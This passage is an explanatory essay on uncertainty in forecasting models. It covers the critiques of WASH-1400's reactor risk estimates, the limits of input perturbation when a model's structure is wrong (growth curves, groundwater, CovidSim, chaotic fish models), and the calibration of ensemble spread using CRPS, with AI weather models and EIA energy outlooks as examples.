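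The study team did try to allow for common causes, but the reviewers thought that its method, the "square-root bounding model", was arbitrary. The team calculated a low and a high probability and took the square root of their product. For the failure of three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut down the reactor, the steps were:

- The chance that one rod fails is 10⁻⁴.
- If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². This is the low estimate.
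- If 1% of single failures involve all three rods, the chance is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. This is the high estimate.
- The square root of 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The low estimate was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the low and high estimates on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the procedure's result. If the two estimates are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the assumed log-normal distribution, its mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the high estimate.

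The team also failed to carry some uncertainties through to the final result, including those about the control rods, some of the ways the containment building could fail, and the effects of radiation on health. The reviewers were less worried about the use of log-normal distributions everywhere. Some of these distributions fitted the data badly, but the reviewers thought this would rarely cause an error larger than a factor of two or three.

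A single event could change some of the estimates substantially. During a test in Germany, operators found that a reactor's emergency shutdown system did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 a year. If monthly tests leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system is out of action for about 0.0015 × 2/52 = 0.00006 of the time. That fraction is four to five times the study's estimate of the chance that the system would fail when needed.

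The reviewers also found reasons why the study's risk estimate might be too high. The study made little allowance for operators improvising, as they had during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It also used cautious assumptions from safety regulation, where overstating risk is normal practice.

In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, which gives a 2.5% chance of at least one melt. A rate five times higher, at the top of the stated range, gives 12%. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low or the range too narrow, but one event could not show which.

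### The replies

The electricity industry agreed that the ranges were too narrow but not that the risk had been underestimated. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, compared the Lewis review with its own earlier reviews and concluded that the error bars were most likely too small by a factor of 13 and the mean too high by a factor of 12. It considered it implausible that the risk had been understated by a factor of 4 or more.

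Two papers in *Nuclear Technology* continued the argument in 1981. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* compared the predictions with the operating record of American reactors, and defended EPRI's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". In *WASH-1400: Quantifying the Uncertainties*, Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche raised the uncertainty factors for deaths soon after an accident, from 4 to 15 for the number of deaths and from 5 to 20 for the probability. They also thought the medians might be too high, by factors of 5 and 12.

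Setting each of the study's medians to 1 shows what these changes do together:

| Quantity | Range in the study | Range after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of early deaths | 0.25 to 4 | 0.013 to 3 |
| Probability | 0.2 to 5 | 0.004 to 1.7 |

The ratio between the top and bottom of the range for the probability rises from 25 to 400, which hardly supports the claim that the original bounds were only slightly too narrow. If EPRI's factor of 13 refers to the same ratio, it gives a similar figure of 325 (25 × 13). But the range widens at the bottom, while its top falls by two-thirds. A regulator who cared mainly about the worst plausible case would therefore have found the new ranges more reassuring, despite their much greater width.

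Lewis's group had declined to say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so the main disagreement was about the centre of the range. A hand-chosen σ controls only the width. If the median is too high by a factor of 12, a range extending a factor of 5 either side of it excludes the true value, however carefully someone chose the 5.

### The case for judgement

Lewis and colleagues thought the subjective probabilities in the NRC's study were "necessary and appropriate", because the study could not have reached any numerical conclusion without them. Holding an uncertain input fixed is also a judgement, since it sets that input's σ to zero.

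Their example of good judgement was horse racing, where the betting odds at the start of a race agree closely with the results over many races. Bettors see the outcome within minutes, which reactor engineers rarely do. But the engineers never had to guess the probability of a core melt directly. They judged individual steps, many of which they had seen happen. The reviewers were most concerned about steps nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel. They wanted analysts to label these clearly and to be cautious about any result that depended on them.

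When data were very poor, the reviewers preferred upper and lower bounds to a single estimate, as long as the analysts carried the bounds through the whole calculation. They also valued the study for comparing accidents with one another. It had identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had not changed its research and inspection priorities enough in response. Such a ranking can be right even when the intervals are badly wrong, for example if all the failure rates are too low by a similar factor.

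### Widening the experts' ranges

Analysts of later nuclear plants kept the study's ranges but assumed that the experts had been overconfident. They treated the stated 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th, so each range was meant to contain 60% of possible values instead of 90%. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution is only about half as far from the centre as the 95th, so the change nearly doubles σ.

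For the diesel, the 90% range would widen from 1%–10% to 0.3%–30%. The median failure rate stays at 3.2%. The correction is meant only to widen the range, but it also doubles the mean, from about 4% to 8%, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail.

The size of the correction is also a judgement. In *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, Martz (1984) estimated how much experts differ and used this to calculate how much widening the bias could justify. In one case the most he could justify was treating the 5th percentile as the 12th, not the 20th. This would give the diesel a range of about 0.6% to 16%. In another case the usual method gave a distribution more than a hundred times broader than his. Apostolakis (1985) responded in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis*, and Martz replied in the same issue of the journal.

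The choice matters less once a plant has records of its own. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, started from general failure rates in published sources and updated them for a particular plant using Bayes' theorem, which combines an earlier belief with new data. Suppose a plant's diesels fail 3 times in 100 test starts. The original range of 1%–10% becomes about 1.3%–5.9%, and the widened range of 0.3%–30% becomes nearly the same, about 1.0%–6.2%. The NRC has moved in this direction. According to NRC staff, one of its offices asked another in 2004 to update the failure probabilities in its plant models with recent data.

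A system like CERES has no such records for its inputs yet, so the correction can change its intervals greatly. Suppose an expert said each score was within 0.25 of the truth 90% of the time. With normal errors, this gives σ = 0.25/1.645 = 0.15, the value CERES uses. If the expert's ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time, σ would be 0.30, and the worked region's interval for Phase 3 or worse would widen from 0.50–0.97 to 0.16–0.99.

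## Why perturbing inputs misses errors in model structure

σ describes only errors in the inputs, however well a forecaster chooses it. Every draw goes through the same equation, so if the equation has the wrong form, all the draws share that mistake.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model as M = (S, θ). S covers the model's structure and assumptions such as the shape of the random errors. θ stands for the parameters, whose meaning depends on S. In the household equation, 1.2 is the extra electricity for each cooling degree day only because the equation is a straight line. If use rose with the square of the degree days, no single number would give the extra electricity for each degree day.

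Statisticians routinely allow for uncertainty about a model's parameters, θ, but less often for uncertainty about its structure, S. They commonly search the data for the best structure, S*, and then calculate intervals as if S* were known to be correct. Draper argues that these intervals are often too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about the structure.

He cites a simulation in which Adams applied 114 ways of building a regression to artificial data whose inputs had no relation to the outcome. Adams calculated a p-value for each regression, the chance of getting at least as good a fit from unrelated data. The p-values should have averaged 0.5, but the average was below 0.01 for every procedure that selected its variables automatically, and well below 0.001 for the most flexible ones. A forecaster who used one of these procedures could end up with a convincing equation made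 of irrelevant inputs. Adding noise to those inputs would produce an interval, but its width would have nothing to do with the outcome.

### The argument step by step

The case against relying on input perturbation has three premises:

1. Each run calculates f(x + δ, θ), so each result is something that the model f produces for inputs near x.
2. The real outcome comes from a process that may have a different form from f or depend on things that f omits. It may therefore lie outside the range of results that f produces near x.
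3. More draws locate the ends of the interval more precisely but do not widen it.

The interval can therefore miss the outcome no matter how many times the forecaster runs the model. As Oakley (2009) notes in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, sampling the inputs measures uncertainty about the model's output, not about the real quantity.

This argument shows that an interval can miss. Whether it does depends on how far the model differs from the real process at the date of the forecast. That difference is the structural term in the sum of four variances given earlier, and input perturbation sets that term to zero.

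### Two growth curves

Two simple curves show how the difference can grow. Suppose something has a value of 1 today and grows at a rate of 0.2 a year. If nothing limits it, its value after t years is e^(0.2t), which is exponential growth. If it has a ceiling of 50, it may follow a logistic curve instead:

y = 50 / (1 + 49e^(−0.2t)).

This curve is almost exponential at first and flattens as it approaches 50. Suppose that the logistic curve is the truth, but the forecaster uses the exponential and changes its growth rate by 10% in each direction. (The rate is strictly a parameter, but the forecaster can perturb it just like an input.)

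| Year | Exponential forecast | Range with the rate ±10% | Logistic value | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 10 | 7.4 | 6.0 to 9.0 | 6.6 | Yes |
| 15 | 20 | 14.9 to 27 | 14.5 | No |
| 20 | 55 | 37 to 81 | 26 | No |
| 30 | 403 | 221 to 735 | 45 | No |

The true value leaves the range after about 14 years, and by year 30 the bottom of the range is five times too high. Changing the starting value by 10% instead gives 363 to 444 in year 30, which is no better.

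The forecaster would not have noticed the error in early data, because in year 5 the curves differ by about 3%, less than the measurement error in many economic or biological series. Fitting the exponential to the true values in years 0 and 10 lowers the rate to 0.188. The forecast for year 30 is then 281, with a range of 160 to 494.

An exponential with a rate of 0.127 matches the true value in year 30 but gives 3.5 in year 10, when the true value is 6.6. No rate fits both years. More generally, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) explain in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a parameter has a true value, which the forecaster may not know, when the model's structure is right, but that no set of parameter values makes the model correct when the structure is wrong.

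### When perturbing inputs is enough

Input noise can stand in for a structural error if the two have similar effects on the forecast. The household equation omits humidity. Suppose humidity typically moves a month's electricity use by 24 kilowatt-hours, as much as 20 cooling degree days would. The forecaster can raise σ for degree days from 30 to 36, the square root of 30² + 20², which widens the interval from 910 ± 61 to 910 ± 73. The interval then has the right width, even though the equation still omits humidity.

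CERES's noise amounts to a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.04 in the worked region's log-odds. If the scores were perfectly accurate but the model omitted something that typically moved the log-odds by that much, the interval would still have the right width.

For this to work, the forecaster has to know the typical size of the structural error, and the error has to behave like input noise. The growth curves meet neither condition. To reproduce the effect of the ceiling, the forecaster would have to cut the growth rate by 6% for year 10, 37% for year 30 and 61% for year 50. The error is also always in the same direction, while the noise is symmetrical.

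A structural error may also affect many forecasts at once. None of the six kinds of data in CERES measures food aid. If donors cut aid to twenty countries in the same month, CERES could underestimate the risk in all twenty. Noise drawn separately for each country would tend to average out.

The structural choice can also be made an input. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is nearly exponential, so a forecaster who is unsure whether growth will level off can use the logistic equation and draw the ceiling at random. If the ceiling is drawn log-uniformly between 20 and 5,000 and the rate stays at 0.2, the 90% interval is 5.9 to 7.4 in year 10 and 25 to 365 in year 30. Both intervals contain the true value, and the second is much wider because the ceiling has a larger effect on the forecast by year 30.

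Draper calls this approach continuous model expansion. In an early example from 1962, the statisticians George Box and George Tiao reanalysed Darwin's measurements of plant heights. Ronald Fisher had assumed normally distributed errors, and Box and Tiao instead used a family of symmetrical distributions that includes the normal. In a simpler case from Oakley, a regression with age as a variable and one without it can be written as a single regression in which the coefficient for age has some chance of being exactly zero.

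An analyst can only code alternatives that someone has thought of, and there are far too many possible structures to code them all. Draper's example is a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a model that assumes nothing needs 1,023 probabilities. A model that makes the usual assumption, that the observations are independent and have the same chance of being a yes, needs only one. Ten observations cannot show which of the other possible structures are plausible, so an analyst must rule out nearly all of them in advance. Averaging over several models has the same limit. Oakley considers averaging useful but says it cannot fully account for structural uncertainty, because it treats one of the listed models as true.

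A structural error may also be too small to matter. The exponential forecast was adequate for 14 years, so a planner who needed only a ten-year forecast would have lost little by using it. But a good record at ten years does not show that the model works at thirty. Evidence for that has to come from the same kind of forecast over a similar period.

Perturbation intervals can also be too wide when σ is large, as Phillips suspected of his own results from the world economic model. But widening an interval compensates poorly for the wrong model structure. If the forecaster in the growth example varies the rate by 37%, the range in year 30 runs from about 45 to 3,600. The true value is at the bottom, and almost all of the range is above the ceiling. In year 10, the range widens to between 3.5 and 15, although the original range of 6.0 to 9.0 was wide enough.

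### Rival models of the same groundwater

Groundwater models are a good test case because hydrologists cannot see what they are modelling. They infer the layers of sand and clay from scattered boreholes, and two geologists can draw different layers from the same boreholes. Hydrologists then calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until it matches measurements such as the water level in wells.

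A model with the wrong structure can still fit the measurements after calibration. Suppose one geologist thinks a layer of sand 30 metres thick carries the water, while another thinks clay blocks all but 10 metres of it. Measured water levels and flows determine the product of the thickness and the conductivity, which is how easily water moves through the sand. If that product is 300 square metres a day, the conductivity is 10 metres a day in the thick layer and 30 in the thin one. Both models match the measurements equally well.

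Two groundwater models can carry the same amount of water through sand layers of different thickness. If one layer is a third as thick as the other, water moves through it three times as fast, so the models disagree about how long pollution takes to reach a well. If the water level falls by 2 metres per kilometre and a quarter of the sand's volume is open space, the water takes 34 years to travel a kilometre in the thick layer and 11 years in the thin one. A hydrologist who used the thick layer and varied its conductivity by 10% would report a range of 31 to 38 years.

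In *Model uncertainty*, Højberg and Refsgaard (2005) built three groundwater models, each from a different interpretation of the geology, and calibrated them against groundwater levels and streamflow. They then varied each model's parameters by Monte Carlo simulation and calculated intervals for its predictions.

The intervals differed greatly from one model to another. Most of the discrepancies were in kinds of data not used for calibration. The researchers concluded that uncertainty about the geology matters more as predictions move away from the kinds of data used to calibrate a model. This is a serious problem for forecasting, since people often want to predict something they have not been able to measure.

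The comparison shows that one model's interval does not represent what the other models would predict. A test against measurements can help show which interval is closest to the truth, or whether any of them is. In *Assessment of hydrological model predictive ability given multiple conceptual geological models* (2012), Seifert, Sonnenborg and colleagues, including Højberg and Refsgaard, built six models of a 465-square-kilometre area. The models differed only in their geology. The team tested them against measured groundwater levels and discharge with differential split-sample tests, in which hydrologists calibrate a model under one set of conditions and test it under another. This is much closer to real forecasting than checking the fit under unchanged conditions.

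### CovidSim

In March 2020, the British government relied partly on CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, to decide how to respond to COVID-19. The model simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) tested how far uncertainty in the model's inputs could explain the gap between its forecasts and the deaths that followed.

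They counted 940 inputs, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the model's developers, they tried varying 60 of them and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each a uniform distribution, with limits from data or expert knowledge, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both scenarios, schools and universities were closed, infected people isolated, their households quarantined and everyone kept their distance.

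The scenarios differed in the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody takes precautions. They also differed in the weekly number of new intensive-care cases at which the government would close schools and universities and require social distancing, and in the lower number at which it would lift these measures.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
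| Reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases to start and stop measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average spread of forecast deaths (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

The model amplified uncertainty in the inputs by a factor of two to three. In the stricter scenario, the original forecast was 8,700 deaths, and the current version of the model gives 9,500 with standard inputs. The average across the runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times the original figure. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the time between catching the virus and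 becoming infectious.

Even these wide intervals did not capture the actual number of UK deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly underestimated deaths and the looser one came closer, but the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. Edeling and colleagues concluded that analysts had to understand the effects of the model's structure and of the scenario, as well as measure uncertainty in the inputs.

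The study is strong evidence that perturbing some inputs can miss the outcome even when the interval is wide. It is weaker evidence that the model's structure was at fault, because Edeling and colleagues fixed several important quantities that a forecaster could have perturbed, including the reproduction number and the date the epidemic began. The start date alone could explain a large error. If deaths double every four days, an epidemic that starts two weeks earlier will have caused about 11 times as many deaths by any given date in the early phase. The team thought the epidemic must have started earlier than the original forecasts assumed. They also estimated the intensive-care thresholds from data and got similar results.

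To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to vary the scenario settings as well and check whether the intervals then contained the actual deaths. If they did, the original perturbations had left out inputs that mattered, and if not, the model's structure would be a more likely cause. The Imperial team had not claimed that its settings would match the deaths of the following months. Its main conclusion, that the country would need several measures at once, does not depend on the exact number of deaths.

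### Small errors in chaotic models

The growth curves took 14 years to separate. In a chaotic model, tiny differences can become large much sooner. The best-known example is the butterfly effect, in which a small error in today's weather data ruins a forecast two or three weeks ahead. Forecasters account for this by running the model from many slightly different starting states and reporting the spread of results, which is a form of input perturbation.

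Frigg and colleagues, a group of philosophers and statisticians based mainly at the London School of Economics, argue that this does not work when the model itself is slightly wrong. Their example is a pond of fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that each week

r(next week) = 4r(1 − r).

This equation, the logistic map, is related to the logistic curve, but the population grows so fast that it repeatedly shoots up and crashes. The true rule is 90% of this expression plus 0.32 × r(1 − 2r² + r³). The two rules' predictions for one week ahead never differ by more than 0.005.

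Starting both rules at r = 0.3 shows how the error grows:

| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Frigg and colleagues ran each rule from 1,024 starting points close to the true one. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, so the forecaster gave a very low probability to what actually happened. The runs with the true rule still gave a useful forecast, so varying the starting points worked as intended when the model's structure was right. The group repeated the test from 2,048 other initial distributions. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities agreed with the correct ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the original example.

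The four-week forecasts looked good, but they were not accurate enough to set betting odds. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that takes bets on the number of fish four weeks ahead and sets its odds from the forecaster's probabilities. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish each bet a tenth of their money on outcomes within a fixed band of probabilities, such as those between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times as much money as they started with. Frigg and colleagues then simulated 2,048 casinos, each with £1 million, and all went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

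The gamblers win because the casino loses a lot when it underestimates a small probability. If it gives a 1% chance to something that happens 5% of the time, it pays £100 on a winning £1 bet, so the gambler gets back £5 on average and the casino loses £4. If it gives a 20% chance to something that happens 10% of the time, the gambler gets back 50p on average and the casino gains only 50p. The casino also charges no margin, unlike a real bookmaker or insurer, but a margin would help only if it were larger than the errors in the probabilities.

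Frigg and colleagues call the damage from small structural errors the "hawkmoth effect", a term coined by Erica Thompson. They hold that it is a general problem for non-linear models, in which effects are not proportional to causes, and base this on mathematical work on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change in its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. In 1966, Stephen Smale proved that some systems cannot be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a non-linear model for prediction should have to show that it is stable. They acknowledge that they have plausible arguments, not proofs, that probability forecasts will go wrong in unstable systems.

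Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, replied that this is an argument by analogy and that most of the claims are overstated. One difference is that a climate projection estimates how long-run averages will change, for example when greenhouse gases increase, and does not depend on knowing the exact state of the atmosphere today. The fish example partly supports their reply. By weeks 16 and 32, the two sets of results had become more similar again, because each was approaching the long-run pattern of its own rules. Frigg and colleagues respond that similar rules need not have similar long-run patterns in other systems.

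Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, challenged the mathematics. A system fails to be structurally stable if even one nearby system behaves differently, but most nearby systems could still behave almost identically, and the one that differs might take a very long time to do so. The usual definition also does not apply to the fish equation, because it covers only rules that can be run backwards. Shares of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84 the next week, so a share of 0.84 is not enough to work out the previous week's share.

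Nabergall and colleagues also objected to how the group measured closeness. They proved that a modeller can add a little of any function to a rule like the logistic map and keep the one-week error as small as desired. So many rules count as close by this measure that some will diverge from the original and others will stay near it indefinitely. The fish example therefore shows that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, but not how often this happens.

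Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that these criticisms fail. They restate the claim more narrowly, saying that structural error limits probability forecasts in principle if the model is structurally unstable. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that both sides agree structural error can be a problem in some cases and disagree mainly about how many. Lam adds that Smale's theorem does not rule out that whole classes of models are stable, and these could include some climate models.

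One of the clearest real examples comes from the critics themselves. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, the European weather centre, ECMWF, and its American counterpart, NCEP, each ran a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The European forecasts correctly predicted landfall near New York, while the American ones predicted that the storm would move out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to small differences between the models than to uncertainty about the starting conditions. A city official who saw only the American forecasts would have had no reason to prepare, even though the forecasters had varied the starting conditions.

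The same critics say such cases are exceptions. Weather and climate modellers report that small changes in model structure usually have little effect on their results. But the critics also accept that structural errors are the main reason weather forecast errors grow, and that better modelling of physical processes has produced much of the improvement in those forecasts. They conclude that the question can't be settled for all non-linear models at once, so modellers have to examine the evidence for each one.

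## Setting the scale from past forecast errors

Weather services have long records of their own errors, so they can choose how much noise to add by trying several perturbation scales on past dates and keeping the one at which the ensemble's spread matches its error. Forecasters of energy use or economic growth see far fewer outcomes. Some skip the perturbations and build an interval directly from past errors.

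### Matching the spread to the error

Suppose an ensemble has M members, x₁ to x_M, with an average of x̄, and the outcome is y. Over many past forecasts, the forecaster calculates

spread² = average of Σ(xₘ − x̄)² / (M − 1)

error² = average of (y − x̄)²

The square root of error² is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. In a sound ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member. It then varies around the centre of the distribution with a variance of spread², while the ensemble's average varies around the same centre with a variance of spread²/M. The two add up:

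error² = (1 + 1/M) × spread².

With 50 members, the RMSE should be about 1% larger than the spread. If it is much larger than that, the intervals are too narrow and σ should go up.

The household forecast has a standard deviation of 37.4 kilowatt-hours when σ is 30 degree days for one input and 2 cents for the other. If forecasts for past summers had an RMSE of 44.4 kilowatt-hours, the forecaster would multiply both values of σ by 1.19, to 35.7 degree days and 2.4 cents. The 90% interval would widen from ±61 to ±73 kilowatt-hours.

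This comparison uses averages over many forecasts, so an ensemble that is too narrow before storms and too wide on calm days can still pass it.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Forecasters often choose a scale by its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole distribution of forecasts against the outcome. For any threshold x, the ensemble gives a probability F(x) that the outcome will be x or less. A Brier score compares that probability with what happened, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

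CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 if it is not. For an ensemble, this equals

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xₘ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xₘ − xₖ|.

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The other is half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error. If the household uses 950 kilowatt-hours, three possible forecasts score as follows:

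| Members | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 880, 910, 940 | 40 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 710, 910, 1,110 | 146.7 | 88.9 | 57.8 |

Some spread improves the score, but too much makes it worse than having none.

The CRPS is a blunt tool for choosing σ, however. If the errors are normal with standard deviation e and the ensemble is normal with spread s, the average score is

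√(2/π) × (√(s² + e²) − s/√2).

The CRPS is lowest when the spread s equals the error e, but it changes little when s is close to e. A spread 20% too small raises the score by only 1%, although the 90% intervals contain 81% of outcomes. A spread half the right size raises it by 8%, and the intervals contain 59%. A forecaster who chooses σ by the CRPS therefore also needs to compare spread and error.

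### Three AI weather models in August 2022

Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tuned four kinds of perturbation and tested them on three AI weather models: FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO. The models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Each produces a single forecast from a given starting state, in six-hour steps, so to get ensembles the researchers perturbed the starting state 50 times and ran the models up to ten days ahead. They compared the results with ERA5 for August 2022, when Pakistan had catastrophic floods and southern China had a record heatwave.

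Two of the methods add random noise that is similar in neighbouring places. The other two use bred vectors, patterns of error that grow quickly in the model. To make one, the researchers add a small random change to a single variable, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. They run the model for six hours with and without the change, subtract one result from the other, and rescale the difference to a fixed size. The rescaled difference becomes the next change, and after three rounds the fastest-growing patterns tend to dominate. The researchers add the pattern to the starting state for one ensemble member and subtract it for another, so the pair stays centred on the original state.

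| Method | Pattern | Size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random field with a set correlation between places | 0.35 × normal variation |
| Perlin | Smooth random field interpolated from a grid | 0.0875 × normal variation |
| Centred bred vectors | Fast-growing errors | 0.035 × normal variation |
| Huge Ensembles | Fast-growing errors | 0.35 × the model's own error after 48 hours |

Normal variation is the standard deviation of each weather variable in ERA5 from 1990 to 2020. If the temperature at a location has a standard deviation of 4°C, the Gaussian noise there has a standard deviation of 1.4°C. The scaling factors cannot be compared directly between methods because the perturbation patterns differ in size before scaling.

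Almeida and colleagues chose these scales by trying a range of values in ten-member ensemble forecasts that started at four times on 15 August 2022 and ran for five days. They looked for a low CRPS, a low RMSE and a spread close to the error. The chosen values did best for most combinations of model and weather variable, and the team used them for every variable and for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

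The tuning date falls inside the month used for the evaluation, so the test was not entirely on new data. The map of the spread over Pakistan shows a three-day forecast for 18 August, which would have started on the tuning date. The overlap probably did not change the main results, because it helped all four methods and the perturbed ensembles still did worse overall than both ECMWF's conventional ensemble and AIFS ENS, an AI model trained to produce probabilities.

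Every perturbation method improved on the single forecasts, but the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. Across the 12 combinations of model and method, the method explained less than 10% of the variation in CRPS and RMSE, and the interaction between model and method explained a similarly small share.

The method had more influence on the spread. One day ahead, it explained 30% to 50% of the variation in spread for five of the six weather variables. For the sixth, the height of the 500-hectopascal level, the spread depended mostly on the pairing of model and method. This is plausible because the bred vectors start from that variable and use the model to develop the pattern. By day ten, the model was the main source of variation in spread too.

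Forecast skill for extreme rain in Pakistan depended heavily on the model. The researchers scored how well forecasts separated extreme days from other days, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One day ahead, GraphCast with bred vectors scored about 0.86, while SFNO stayed below 0.44 with every method. SFNO relies on an additional model to predict rain, and its scores may be low because that model was trained on ERA5 data rather than on SFNO's forecasts.

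These shares depend on which models the team compared, and a different set of three, without one so weak on rain, could give the method a larger share. Tuning each method separately also removed most of the differences in the size of the noise, so the result is good evidence that the pattern of the noise matters little once its size is right, but it does not show that size is unimportant. Almeida and colleagues conclude that size matters more than pattern. They suggest that an earlier study found Gaussian noise less effective because that study's noise was smaller and uncorrelated between neighbouring places.

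### What a tuned scale can hide

In the household example, tuning raised σ by 19% but does not identify why the errors were larger than expected. The missing humidity variable could be the cause, since its typical effect of 24 kilowatt-hours would produce exactly this RMSE. If so, the tuned σ would no longer estimate the error in the inputs.

This can make the interval too narrow when the inputs improve. Suppose a better weather forecast halves the real error in degree days from 30 to 15. The forecaster halves the tuned σ as well and gets an interval of ±40. But the error from humidity has not changed, so the interval should be ±52, and the ±40 interval contains only 80% of outcomes. A sensitivity analysis based on the tuned σ would also overstate the value of better temperature forecasts.

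The Huge Ensembles method deliberately includes model error in σ. It sets the noise in proportion to each model's error after 48 hours, so a worse model gets more noise even if its starting data are just as good.

A single scale also can't fit every lead time if model error grows at a different rate from input error. Suppose the starting state contributes an error of 1 on day one and 2 on day five, while the model contributes 0.5 on day one and 3 on day five. The total errors are 1.12 and 3.61, so σ must be multiplied by 1.12 for day one but by 1.80 for day five. With the day-one scale, a 90% interval contains 69% of outcomes on day five, and with the day-five scale, it contains 99% on day one.

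In the weather study, this problem is extreme at the start of each forecast. The unperturbed forecast starts from ERA5, which is also the reference for measuring its error, so its initial error is zero. The Gaussian ensemble already has a spread of 0.35 times normal variation at that point. A scale that matches spread to error several days later must therefore be too large at the start.

A single σ also did not suit every variable. After tuning, the spread in temperature was close to that of ECMWF's ensemble, especially for FuXi with Perlin noise, but the spread in rainfall was too small at every spatial scale. A forecaster could tune a separate σ for each output, but because all the outputs come from the same perturbed inputs, each σ would need its own ensemble, and the ensembles together would not describe one consistent state of the weather.

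Once enough outcomes are known, CERES's developer could choose the σ that gives the averaged probabilities the best Brier score. That σ would partly correct for overconfident weights, so it would not measure how accurate the rainfall or conflict data were.

### Energy forecasts and official scenarios

A forecaster can avoid these problems by leaving out the perturbations. In 1971, Williams and Goodman published a method that collects the errors of past forecasts made equally far ahead and places their distribution around the new forecast. Those errors reflect everything that went wrong, including bad inputs, wrong parameters and missing variables, so the forecaster doesn't need to separate the causes.

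Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*, which makes projections for decades ahead. They studied 18 quantities, including fuel prices, electricity sales and coal production. They compared four ways of making a distribution:

- the past errors as they were
- the past errors shifted so that their median was zero
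- a normal distribution with the standard deviation of the past errors, centred on EIA's forecast
- a normal distribution based on how much the quantity itself had changed over periods of the same length

The distributions were built from earlier data and evaluated by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on EIA's outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009. The normal distribution based on past errors ranked first for nine of the 18 quantities and second for five. It also scored significantly better than EIA's own scenarios for all 18.

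The range between EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values, so it was a poor guide to what might happen. The range is narrow because most of the scenarios change only one or a few assumptions at a time, as the Social Security trustees do when they vary a single assumption. EIA doesn't present these scenarios as prediction intervals.

Using the past errors unchanged did worse because they carried over EIA's past bias. Except for coal production and home energy use, EIA's forecasts had not kept missing in the same direction, and correcting them for their earlier median error made them less accurate.

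Forecast errors vary greatly between quantities, so a single convention for all of them can work poorly. For outlooks from 1982 to 2016, the standard deviation of the error five years after publication was about 8% for petroleum consumption and 0.67 on a natural logarithmic scale for the oil price. If errors on that scale are normally distributed, a forecast of $70 a barrel has a 90% interval from $23 to $210.

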